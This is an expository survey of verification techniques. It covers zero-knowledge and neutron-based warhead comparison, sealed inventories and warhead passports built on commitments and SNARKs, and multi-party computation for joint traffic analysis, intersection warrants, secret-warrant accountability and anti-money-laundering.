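| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake would fail a test that rejects objects below 0.05 but pass one with a threshold of 0.01. Philippe and colleagues suggested a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

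The noise was also larger than in the ideal protocol. Calibrating the detectors added some, and so did the host's own measurement of the reference. The amount added by the host's measurement depends on the secret image, and could leak information if many inspections used the same imperfect measurement. The host can make this noise as small as it likes by measuring the reference for longer, but the marble version doesn't need this step.

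All five trials used the reference preload, so the experiment tested the physics of the comparison but not the inspector's random choice. It also used only one orientation and one neutron energy. It provided good evidence that preloading works, but did not show how well the method would detect subtle changes in a real weapon.

### Telling isotopes apart

The Princeton beam's neutrons, at 14 million electronvolts, penetrate thick objects well but are poor at distinguishing isotopes. Glaser and colleagues noted in 2013 that such neutrons cause fission at similar rates in uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and uranium-238, which can't. A fake with the right shape but the wrong mix of uranium isotopes might therefore be hard to detect. They proposed adding measurements at lower energies. Glaser and Goldston later simulated a lower-energy measurement that distinguished two plutonium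 spheres of the same size, one with 93.7% plutonium-239 and the other with 81.2%.

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a way to test an object's isotopes as well as its geometry, using a physical version of a hash to protect the measurement. The host adds metal foils whose thicknesses it keeps secret, so the measured spectrum depends on both the warhead and the foils. Two identical warheads measured with the same foils give the same spectrum, but the inspector can't separate the warhead's contribution from the foils'.

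Later MIT work used slower neutrons, which certain isotopes absorb strongly at specific energies. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018), a simulation study, estimated that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) demonstrated experimentally that the method can compare two objects' isotopes and geometry.

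The secrecy here is slightly weaker than in the ideal Princeton protocol because the inspector may learn the combined amount of material in the object and the secret filter. If the total were 6 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector would know that the object contained at most 6 kilograms. According to the 2019 paper, a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this upper limit too loose to be useful.

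### Sandia's objections and the replies

On 3 September 2014, a panel at Sandia National Laboratories spent a day examining the *Nature* protocol. Its members knew radiation detection, cryptography and arms control, and one had also taken part in an exercise that the protocol's inventors organised to find its flaws. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues published the discussion in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) and a shorter version in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*.

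The panel liked the inspector's late choice of detectors and thought it could be useful with other kinds of measurement. It liked the preloaded detectors too, but considered them closer to a template with a physical information barrier than to a zero-knowledge proof. A prover in cryptography can answer a thousand challenges in a moment, but a neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that anyone would make many more than a few tens of measurements per object.

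Testing many items together makes this problem much smaller. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 weapons and one reference. The host prepares 26 preloads, and the inspector assigns them to the items at random. A host with one fake, and one preload to match it, escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair the two, which has a probability of 1/26, or about 4%. Testing the 25 weapons separately, with five rounds each and two exposures per round, would take 250 exposures at each orientation. Testing them as a batch takes 26 and gives nearly the same assurance against a single fake.

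Real measurements can also be wrong. If a test misses a mismatched preload with probability *β*, the host's chance of escaping detection in one test of *n* items is at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*), according to the 2016 paper. With ten items and a *β* of 0.1, this is 19%. Philippe and colleagues thought this might be enough to deter cheating, and repeated tests would lower the host's chance of escape. Whether it would deter a state surely depends on how much that state would gain from one hidden warhead.

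The panel's worry about leaks is harder to answer. Zero knowledge holds only when everything matches, but an honest host may misplace an object by a few millimetres, and the edges of its parts would then show up in the counts. A wrong dose would also expose some of the preload, and with no dose, the inspector would see the complete negative of the warhead. Even errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many.

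The 2013 paper had already suggested shuffling the detectors before reading their counts, a partial remedy that the panel also arrived at. The inspector would then see that some counts were wrong but not where. The panel wasn't sure this would be enough, since the spread of the counts might still reveal information.

Glaser and Goldston also suggested a commitment. The parties photograph the detectors without developing the film, and the host checks the detectors in private. If they reveal no secrets, the host releases them, and the inspector compares them with the photographs. This protects an honest host from its own mistakes, but a cheating host could refuse to release detectors that exposed a fake and blame poor alignment. The panel had warned that letting the host withhold results would reduce the value of the inspector's choice, so the parties would at least need a strict limit on refusals.

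Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but this would normally reveal part of the preload. In the 2016 version of the protocol, the inspector can select used detectors, have the bubbles removed by pressure, and expose the detectors again to check that they work. This tests the detectors without revealing information about the warhead, but it does not show that the whole setup would reject a fake.

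Some of the panel's objections are about politics more than physics. A host might fail a test on purpose to keep its rivals uncertain about its arsenal. Other countries might also want evidence that the two parties were not colluding, which a zero-knowledge transcript can't provide.

### A mask in place of a preload

Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes another weakness of the Princeton method. Because the preload is secret, the inspector has to stay away from the detectors until the measurement is over. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) describes one way to address this. The inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, and can later recognise each detector by its pattern.

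Peter Marleau, a physicist who had served on the Sandia panel, removed the preload. His system, CONFIDANTE, puts a single detector inside a rotating mask, with one object on each side. The mask is anti-symmetric, meaning that wherever one half has an opening, the opposite half is solid. So when the mask hides part of one object, it exposes the corresponding part of the other.

Suppose objects A and B would each add 1,000 neutrons to the count without the mask. At one angle, the mask might let through 70% of A's neutrons and 30% of B's, and at another angle 20% and 80%. The total is 1,000 at both angles. If B's unmasked count were only 900, the totals would be 970 and 920, so the count would vary as the mask turned. A steady count means that the objects match, as far as the mask can resolve them. Because nobody loads a secret into the instrument, the inspector could in principle examine it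 before, during and after the measurement.

Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster tested CONFIDANTE with hollow hemispheres of plutonium oxide (*Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, 2018). With two hemispheres in matching positions, 25 hours of data showed no significant variation in the count. After the team turned one hemisphere, 15 hours of data were enough to detect the mismatch. The team could also reconstruct an image of the difference, so a misaligned pair of genuine warheads could leak information here too. Not recording the mask's angle would prevent this, and the inspector doesn't need the angle to check whether the count is steady.

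By 2025, Sandia had added a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, and replaced the computer with a simple counter. According to Marleau's final summary report on COGNIZANT (2025), the inspectors first check the equipment with a trusted neutron source. The host then sets the mask to an angle of its choosing, and the inspectors start the counter. An alarm shows whether the count has crossed an agreed minimum or maximum, but the inspectors don't see the count itself. The parties repeat this at other angles. Hiding the count brings back a small information barrier, though a counter with two alarms is far easier to check than a computer.

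The team tested this procedure with moving radioactive sources that imitated rings, using equal rings for a match and unequal ones for a mismatch. They reported the results that December in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025). Over twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates for mismatched objects agreed with the model's predictions within its uncertainties. The team judged these rates high enough to encourage compliance, which is a weaker claim than saying the procedure would catch every fake.

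In August 2025, Marleau's team took both instruments to Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. They measured two assemblies that resembled weapons but had no explosives or electrical parts, and Marleau reports success in both a matching and a non-matching case. The plan allowed the team to measure one object twice for the matching case if they had no identical pair, so the match may not have involved two different assemblies. The objects were still much closer to warheads than metal cubes are. Long or repeated measurements might leak some design information, because the count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask's openings pass the detector.

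### The first genuine warhead

All of these methods compare objects, so a perfect result shows only that the objects are alike. The Sandia panel pointed out that all the items a host declares could match because they are all empty containers. At least one object has to be a warhead that the inspector already trusts, often called the "golden" warhead, and the panel saw no way around this.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random, because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own deterrent. The panel replied that a state might install a few fakes in advance in the hope that one would be picked, and suggested picking several warheads and comparing them with one another. If a fifth of the missiles in a field carried fakes, five random picks would all be fakes only about 0.03% of the time, and a mix of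 real and fake warheads would fail to match. The deception would work reliably only if nearly all the missiles carried fakes, which would defeat the purpose of having the missiles.

This works fairly well for warheads on missiles. It doesn't help with a type that exists only in storage, and stored weapons are a large part of the reason for wanting these methods. For those types, the inspector would have to rely on the weapon's documented history or on some other measurement. An information barrier that checks attributes could provide that measurement, but the parties would then have to trust the kind of machine they were trying to avoid, although they would need it for only a few objects.

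The Princeton protocol also requires the golden warhead to be present at every comparison, so the inspector needs seals, cameras or guards to be sure that nobody has swapped it between comparisons. The panel asked whether some protocol could compare an item today with the golden warhead as it was years earlier, and left the question open.

Chains of comparisons help somewhat. If A matches a trusted warhead and B matches A, then B can be trusted too. Marleau and colleagues point out that the comparisons could begin before the parties have agreed on a trusted warhead. But the inspector must keep track of every object in the chain. Each match also allows for small differences, which could add up until the last object in a long chain differs noticeably from the first.

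No comparison can reveal a warhead that the host never declared. Glaser and Goldston called this problem very important, but did not address it in their protocol.

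## Tracking warhead stocks with commitments and short proofs, 2005 to 2025

Physical tests can show that a state has at least a certain number of warheads, but a treaty limit is a maximum. To verify a maximum, the inspector must start with a full inventory, known as a *baseline declaration*. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, point out that most states are reluctant to make such a declaration, and that the challenge after one is made would be to confirm that it is correct and complete.

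### Sealed inventories

The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 American study, gives an example of this reluctance. In June 1995 the United States sent Russia a draft agreement on exchanging stockpile data in confidence, and the Russians declined to discuss it. According to the study, states would share detailed inventories only after years of growing trust, but that trust would depend partly on having shared inventories earlier. In the meantime, they would lose the chance to check which weapons the other side was building and dismantling.

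Their solution was to exchange the full inventory at the start in sealed form. The declaring state writes one record per weapon, with its serial number, type, assembly date, status and location, and hands over only a commitment to each record. The other state can later pick a commitment, have it opened and visit the site to check whether the record is true. The number of commitments would reveal the number of weapons, so a state that wanted to hide its total could mix in dummy records.

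If inspectors choose sites at random, a few visits can reveal a large violation with high probability. Suppose a state declares 500 bunkers with ten weapons in each, but secretly keeps twenty in 100 of them. Inspectors who open ten bunkers at random will miss all the overfilled ones with probability 400/500 × 399/499 × … × 391/491, or about 10%, so they have a 90% chance of finding the violation. They can't find a 501st bunker that isn't on the list this way, so the National Academies treat the completeness of a declaration as a separate and difficult problem.

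*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) developed the sealed inventory into a procedure for negotiations. A state commits to a complete declaration at the outset and opens it in stages, so that disclosure and inspections keep pace with diplomacy. If the talks collapse, the unopened part stays secret. The paper applied this procedure to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

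### Warhead passports

An inventory goes out of date as soon as a warhead moves. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, therefore proposed giving each warhead a running record called a *passport*. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes how the centre's team presented the idea to 25 officials and specialists in December 2022. The team had invented realistic passports for 25 American and 25 Russian warheads. One follows a Russian cruise-missile warhead through 27 entries, from production in 2017 to dismantlement in 2022.

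Two members of the team published the full protocol in 2025. In Perry and Zhukov's *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), each passport entry records the time, the warhead's location and status, the operation and the staff responsible. It also lists the serial numbers of the warhead's second stage and of two parts that wear out, the tritium bottle and the battery. Further fields flag and explain exceptional events, and the last field holds the commitment to the same warhead's previous entry. The protocol then works as follows:

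1. The two states agree on the rules that passports must obey, exchange keys and commit to the first record of every warhead.
2. Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner (the prover) writes a new entry. It hashes each field with a separate random string and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment to the entry.
3. The owner computes a SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof, that the new entry may follow the previous one under the rules.
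4. The owner sends the root and the proof. The other state (the verifier) checks the proof and stores the root.
5. At agreed intervals, the verifier issues a *data challenge*. It picks some of the stored roots and names the fields it wants to see. The owner discloses those fields, along with the hashes needed to recompute each root.

The owner derives all its random strings from one secret key. This saves storage, but makes the key about as sensitive as the database.

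Neither government would trust a hash function that the other had chosen, so the protocol uses an American one (SHA-256) and a Russian one (GOST R 34.11-94) side by side. A cheater would have to break both functions to swap a record for a different one with the same hashes. The pairing doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because a leak through either function would expose data.

### A move from a base to a depot

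Suppose a warhead goes from Base A to Depot B. Four-character codes stand in for the real commitments, which are far longer.

| Entry | Time | Location | Operation | Previous commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 08:00 | Base A | Inventory | none | 7F3A |
| 2 | 4 March, 09:00 | Base A | Handed to road crew | 7F3A | 19D2 |
| 3 | 4 March, 15:00 | Depot B | Received from road crew | 19D2 | E05B |
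| 4 | 6 March, 10:00 | Depot B | Inventory | E05B | 4C81 |

The verifier receives only the codes in the last column, mixed in with those of other warheads, and a proof for each.

A year later, the verifier asks about entry 3, and the owner wants to claim falsely that the warhead went to Base C. The falsified entry hashes to A92E, say, which doesn't match the stored E05B. Entry 4 also contains E05B, so it no longer matches the altered entry 3. Changing entry 4 to fit would change its own commitment, 4C81, which the verifier already holds. The stored commitments would have exposed the change even without the links. The links also prevent the owner from quietly dropping an awkward entry from the middle of a passport or moving it to another warhead's.

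The owner might instead try to add a false entry 5 that lists the warhead as back at Base A after another inventory. The SNARK prevents this, because the rules allow only a transport to change a warhead's location.

To prove such rules, the software must turn them into arithmetic. If the permitted sites have the code numbers 4, 7 and 9, the rule that a location *x* must be on the list can become (*x* − 4)(*x* − 7)(*x* − 9) = 0, which is true only for those codes. The software breaks such equations into single multiplications, known as *constraints*. Perry and Zhukov drew up their rules with help from retired American officials who knew both countries' inventory systems. Each entry must be later than the one before. In the American rules, a transfer of custody needs two different people, and a delivery to the missile fields at Minot or Malmstrom must take between 1 and 360 minutes. In the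 Russian rules, a warhead handed to a rail crew must next travel by rail.

Real operations sometimes break rules for innocent reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a Russian train should take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia can't prove that the arrival obeys the rules, so it flags an exception, proves that it has flagged one, and discloses the reason. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. The flag is necessary, but it also lets the owner submit an entry that breaks the rules whenever it is willing to invent an explanation. Limiting this abuse would depend largely on how many explanations the commission was prepared to accept.

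### What it costs

On a rented server with 64 gigabytes of memory, the preparatory calculation for a proof took about 4 minutes 25 seconds per entry, and generating the proof took another 32 minutes 50 seconds. The proof was 384 bytes long, and checking it took about 23 milliseconds. These are averages over 92 Russian and 59 American test cases. Committing to an entry, or preparing the hashes to open one, took less than a second.

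At this speed, one server could prove about 38 entries a day, so for a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, the owner would need roughly 260 such servers running continuously. That is a small expense for a state with thousands of warheads. Perry and Zhukov estimate that the verifier would have to store 22.3 gigabytes over 30 years for such a treaty.

Much of the computation comes from the hash functions. Each side's rules compile to about 23 million constraints, and checking a single Merkle leaf with SHA-256 takes about 826,000 of them. The same check would take about 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for SNARKs, but both governments would have to accept a newer function that neither had chosen.

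The two states may find the setup harder to agree on than the computing costs. The protocol uses a SNARK design called Groth16, which needs the one-time setup with secret numbers described earlier. Changing the treaty rules would require a new setup. The paper lists the setup's parameters among the things the states must agree on, but gives no procedure for producing them. The states could produce them jointly, using a procedure in which forging a proof requires every participant's secret, so each state is safe if it destroys its own.

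### What the proofs leave open

Each of these proofs covers a single step in one warhead's history. None of the published rules covers the total, so the verifier could receive a valid proof for every entry and still not know whether the stock is under a treaty limit. In the 2022 version, the baseline exchange revealed the total, but Perry and Zhukov want the commitments to hide even the number of warheads, which the verifier would learn only gradually through challenges. A treaty that capped warheads would have to give up this secrecy or add a proof about the number of passports.

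Each proof in the chain compares an entry with a hidden predecessor, but the paper describes no proof that this predecessor is among the commitments already sent, or that only one entry follows it. The verifier can check either condition only where the owner opens the links. Digital currencies that use SNARKs face a similar problem because they must prevent people from spending the same hidden coin twice, and a tracking system could probably use their solution.

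More importantly, a false entry that follows the rules passes every check described so far. If the owner's first entry declares an empty container to be a warhead, the passport will track that container for decades without any inconsistency. Only a physical test of the object could reveal the lie. William Moon, who led the technical team, acknowledged at the demonstration that the system also cannot detect warheads that never received a passport.

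Perry and Zhukov argue that the underlying data are trustworthy because both countries need accurate databases for their own purposes. A state with false records might lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. This is a good reason to believe that Russia's internal database is accurate, but a weaker reason to believe that Russia would enter all of it into the treaty system. The team replies that it would be difficult to keep two sets of books and prevent them from contradicting each other at shared sites.

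Data challenges test whether the records are true, if the verifier has something to check them against. Moon likened these challenges to the board game Battleship, in which the player learns something from every answer, hit or miss. The verifier might have an old satellite image of a convoy and ask for entries that should account for it, without saying why. Each answer also limits what the neighbouring entries can be. If an entry shows that a battery was removed at Depot B, the warhead must already have been there with a battery in it.

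Random challenges add some statistical assurance. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) quotes a calculation by the cryptographer Martin Hellman that if a tenth of the data is false, 20 random challenges have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of selecting at least one false item. But a site visit or other evidence must then show that the item is false, and the challenges can't select an undeclared warhead because it has no records.

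Perry and Zhukov require the owner to commit as soon as an event occurs, whereas Brown reports that Moon expected a delay of 30 to 90 days. A prompt commitment leaves the owner less time to adjust its account to what the other side has seen, but a burst of prompt commitments during a crisis would suggest that warheads were being moved.

### Sensors around the warheads

The 2024 report tries to close these gaps with physical monitoring. Warheads are stored and moved within a *closed system* of known storage sites, approved routes and specially certified trucks, railcars, cranes and forklifts. Nobody would allow a sensor on a warhead, so Pomper and colleagues would put sensors on the equipment and the gates. The sensors would record movements without transmitting the data. Inspectors would read the sensors later, or the owner would commit to the readings and open the commitments when challenged.

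When a warhead moves from a truck to a train, the truck's route, the opening of its door, the forklift's movements and the loading of the railcar should all match the passport entry. A SNARK could check the match without revealing the data. To fake the journey to Depot B, the owner would then have to falsify the readings of several instruments consistently. A commercial navigation sensor mentioned in the report costs about $50, so equipping 2,000 vehicles would cost around $100,000, before modifications and tamper protection.

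To find warheads outside the system, the report relies on satellites, radiation detectors at the exits of production plants, and inspections of suspect sites. A hidden stock would need its own stores, guards, vehicles and maintenance crews, and someone might notice any of these. If each secret transfer had a 5% chance of detection, 14 transfers would give a 51% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The 5% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that the transfers are independent, which may not hold because a state that has found a route the satellites don't cover can presumably use it again. There may also be few transfers to detect, since a warhead left in a hidden store moves very rarely, although its tritium and batteries need replacing.

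Pomper and colleagues concede that one or two hidden warheads would be hard to find, but argue that so few would make no strategic difference unless stocks fell far below their present size, and that larger numbers would probably be discovered. This seems reasonable for warheads built after the treaty begins, but is harder to apply to the baseline declaration of existing stocks. The American government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range warheads, so a declaration of 1,200 would fit the estimate even if the true figure were 1,900. Inspectors would have to find the other 700 by looking for the storage sites and equipment that served them.

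Undeclared warheads might also travel inside the closed system alongside declared ones. To catch this, the report recommends detectors that can count individual warheads by their radiation. At the 2022 demonstration, Moon had dismissed radiation detection as too expensive and intrusive, and passports were appealing partly because they avoided it. Passports may still reduce the number of inspections, as he expected, but they don't remove the need for measurements near the weapons.

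All the tests so far have used invented data. When the team gave its demonstration, nobody had systematically tried to defeat the system, and the team had not discussed the cryptography with any Russian counterpart. The political setting has since worsened. The extension of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, ran only until February 2026. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, describes the challenges facing arms control in April 2026 as unprecedented.

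A state could use sealed declarations without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, considers a state that unilaterally limits its silo-based missiles. The state publishes a cryptographically protected declaration, a public source of random numbers selects silos, and satellites photograph those the state then shows to be empty. The satellites provide the outside check that warhead passports lack. This works because silos are large and can't be moved.

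## Finding suspicious patterns in records held by several organisations, 2009 to 2026

A state knows what its warhead records contain before it proves anything about them, but a bank or phone company often doesn't know whether its records contain evidence of wrongdoing. The evidence may only appear when those records are compared with another organisation's. An attack on computer networks can look like a minor disturbance to each operator, and a money launderer can spread payments over several banks so that each sees only a fragment. Privacy law, commercial secrecy and distrust often prevent organisations from pooling their records, but secure multi-party computation lets them search the records together without pooling them.

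### Joint traffic statistics

*SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009) described a software library for network operators who want to compare their traffic in real time. Each network splits its figures by secret sharing and sends the shares to a smaller group of computers called *privacy peers*, which compute the joint result and return it. With nine privacy peers, any four that pool their shares learn nothing about a single network's figures, but five can reconstruct them. The guarantee also assumes that the privacy peers are semi-honest.

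Much of the work consists of checking whether two hidden values are equal, such as two internet addresses that different networks have reported. SEPIA uses a fact about prime numbers for this. If *p* is prime and *c* is a whole number between 1 and *p* − 1, then *c*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. If *c* is 0, the remainder is 0. So for two secret values *a* and *b* smaller than *p*, the expression

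1 − (*a* − *b*)ᵖ⁻¹ modulo *p*

is 1 if the values are equal and 0 if they differ. The privacy peers can compute it on their shares by repeated squaring, without learning *a* or *b*. An earlier method needed 2,592 multiplications to compare two addresses, and for each multiplication every privacy peer has to send a message to every other. SEPIA needs 34. The peers have to do most of these one after another, which is slow for a single comparison, but they can run thousands of comparisons side by side.

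Operators can use this test to find attackers that several of them have noticed. Each network submits a list of events, such as addresses that set off an alarm, and weights each event by how often it happened. The privacy peers reveal an event only if enough networks reported it and its combined weight passes a threshold. With 25 networks, nine privacy peers and 30 events per network, the computation took less than 3.5 minutes, fast enough to keep up with traffic in five-minute blocks. Simpler statistics took under 1.5 minutes. Burkhart and colleagues estimated that a general-purpose system would need about two days for a job that took SEPIA three minutes. These tests stopped at 25 networks, so SEPIA's headline figure of 140 is an extrapolation.

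To test whether joint statistics would be useful, the team replayed 11 days of real traffic from the 17 largest customers of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. The traffic dated from August 2007 and covered a two-day failure of the internet telephone service Skype. A Windows update had made many computers restart, and their Skype programs then scanned the internet for working contact points. The team used the first four days to learn each organisation's normal range and counted anything more than three standard deviations from the mean as an anomaly.

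On average, 65.6% of the anomalous time showed up only in the combined figures, 14.1% only in an organisation's own figures, and 20.3% in both. One badly affected organisation could have had almost a day's warning. Two others could have seen that the disturbance was far stronger in their networks than elsewhere, apparently because they hosted popular Skype contact points. But an organisation that had banned Skype would have received a false alarm. An anomaly that appears only in the combined figures may not affect every organisation, so the 65.6% is not a detection rate. All the traffic came from one provider's customers, so the study did not test whether rival operators would agree to take part.

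Progress towards regular use was slow. In *Privacy Preserving Architectures for Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, Dara and Muralidhara (2016) wrote that private techniques for sharing attack data were still at an early stage, and called for rigorous experiments to show whether joint traffic analysis was practical.

### Matching two lists

Many joint searches look for entries that appear in several lists or more than a certain number of times, as *Collaborative, Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation* points out. When the parties only need the common entries, they can use private set intersection, which is simpler than a general computation.

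Exchanging hashed lists would not protect the entries, because anyone could hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers and look for matches. Private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret exponent from each side. In a small example, organisations A and B do their arithmetic modulo 23. A's two entries hash to 2 and 3, and its secret exponent is 3. B's two entries hash to 3 and 4, and its secret exponent is 5. Each organisation raises its own hashes to its exponent and sends the results to the other, which raises them to its own exponent.

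| Entry | Hash | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A's second | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| B's first | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B's second | 4 | 12 | 3 |

For A's second entry, 3³ is 27, which is 4 modulo 23, and 4⁵ is 1,024, which is 12. The order of the exponents makes no difference, because (*h*³)⁵ and (*h*⁵)³ are both *h*¹⁵. The shared entry therefore becomes 12 on both lists, and the other two become 16 and 3. B also sends 12 for its second entry, but this is a coincidence caused by the small modulus. The exponents must have no factor in common with 22, one less than the modulus, or different entries might give the same result.

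B receives 8 and 4 from A, but would need A's exponent to test a guess about A's list. With a modulus of 23, B could find the exponent by trying all the possibilities. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent structure, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent. A learns which of its entries matched if B returns them in their original order, but only how many matched if B shuffles them first. Either way, each side learns the length of the other's list.

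### Warrants for an intersection

Two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. After a witness saw one of them using a mobile phone near a bank, the FBI obtained *tower dumps* for three of the robberies. A tower dump is a list of the phones that connected to a particular mast around a given time. According to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, the three lists contained about 150,000 numbers, and the only number on all three belonged to one of the robbers. The FBI had also collected the numbers of almost 150,000 other people, and it is not publicly known whether it kept them.

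Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a type of warrant that would have given the FBI only the matching number. The protocol, which the same researchers set out again in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016), works like this:

1. A repository stores the phone records, encrypted with the public keys of several government agencies. This encryption is randomised, so the same phone number looks different each time and nobody can match entries in the repository.
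2. The agencies agree on which tower dumps to compare. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption from every entry and applies a temporary secret exponent, as in the example above.
3. After the last agency's turn, a number that was in all the dumps looks the same in each of them, so the agencies can find the matches without knowing whose numbers they are.
4. If there are many more matches than expected, any agency can stop the process by deleting its exponent.
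5. Otherwise, the agencies work together to undo the exponents on the matching entries and leave the rest encrypted.

This works because the agencies can remove the layers in any order. The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries on three computers. The 2016 version used parallel processing and better hardware, and took 10.5 minutes. Either would be fast enough for an investigation that takes days.

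The choice of agencies matters because they check one another. HuffPost's article suggests involving all three branches of government, with a court approving each warrant and a legislative body counting the warrants. But if all the agencies colluded, they could decrypt the whole repository, so the public would have to trust at least one of them to refuse.

A judge could authorise such a search as a "John Doe" warrant, which describes a suspect without naming one. The warrant would set how many of the dumps a phone number must appear in and how many numbers the agencies may reveal. These limits matter because innocent people can match by chance. Suppose a region has 5 million phones, each dump contains 50,000 of them, and people move around independently. Each phone then has a 1 in 100 chance of being in one dump and a 1 in a million chance of being in all three, so about five phones would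 match by coincidence. If the warrant required a phone to be in only two of the three dumps, about 1,500 would match. Real people share commutes and delivery routes, so the numbers could be considerably higher. The bandits robbed rural banks, and few other people would have had a reason to be near all three.

The 2016 paper adds a protocol for *contact chaining*, which looks for a suspect's associates in the call records of several phone companies. If an average person contacts 30 others, a search out to three steps covers about 30³ = 27,000 people. A single call to a pizza restaurant can add many more, because everyone else who recently called the restaurant is then two steps from the suspect. Segal and colleagues would keep the list encrypted and let the agencies intersect it with other lists, such as tower dumps, before revealing any names. In their tests, the protocol produced 27,000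 encrypted entries in less than two minutes.

### Counting secret warrants

An intersection warrant limits what investigators learn, but the public may still not know how often courts issue such orders. American judges often seal surveillance orders and forbid companies to tell the person under surveillance. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Some secrecy is necessary, since a suspect who knew about an order could destroy evidence. But judges forget to unseal old orders, and outsiders may not know the orders exist. There is also abuse. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on someone she was romantically interested in.

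In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a public ledger that would reveal very little about any single case. The parties can add entries but not change or delete them. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date its seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a SNARK proving that the request fits the order. The company then does the same for the data it hands over. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment.

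In a district with little crime, a new commitment from the local judge might alert a gang even though its contents are sealed. To prevent this, the judge could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts, and the agency could prove that its request fits one of the past month's orders without revealing which one.

The courts can also publish totals without revealing the individual figures. Having all the judges compute together was too slow. A sum over 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and one judge going offline would have stopped the process. Frankle and colleagues therefore had each judge split a figure into twelve shares, one for each of twelve appeal courts, which then did the computation together. The appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the entire federal judiciary. Answering questions such as "how many courts issued more than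 ten orders for Google data?" took much longer, with larger tests taking tens of minutes. The team ran these tests on one computer with random data, so the timings leave out network delays.

The proofs make it harder for an agency to exceed an order or invent one, as long as the company checks the ledger before it hands over data. But if the agency and the company collude, they can avoid posting anything. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match events, and they rely on judges to check the ledger when prosecutors bring the data to court. That check would miss surveillance that never leads to a trial. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposal for public cover sheets inspired the system, called it a proof of concept and told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea.

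### Money laundering across banks

Money launderers often use a *scatter-gather* pattern, in which one account sends money to many others, which pass it on to a single destination. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) considers patterns split between two institutions. Suppose one bank sees account S pay 20 accounts, and another sees account D receive money from 25. If 18 accounts are on both lists, S and D are probably connected, but neither bank can see this alone.

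The paper's method estimates such overlaps by comparing the smallest hash values of two lists instead of every entry. The two lists contain 27 different accounts in total, and a good hash function is equally likely to give any of them the smallest value. The lists have the same smallest value only if it belongs to one of the 18 shared accounts, which has a probability of 18/27, or two-thirds. With 300 different hash functions, the banks would expect about 200 matches. Hashing alone does not keep the account numbers private, because they are as easy to guess and hash as phone numbers, so the banks would also have to protect the comparison.

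*Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) proposes analysing the connections between accounts while the data stay encrypted. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) cites a 2019 protocol that runs PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search rankings, across several institutions' records to detect fraud. It also cites work that applied *federated learning* to fraud at Japanese banks. In this method, each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

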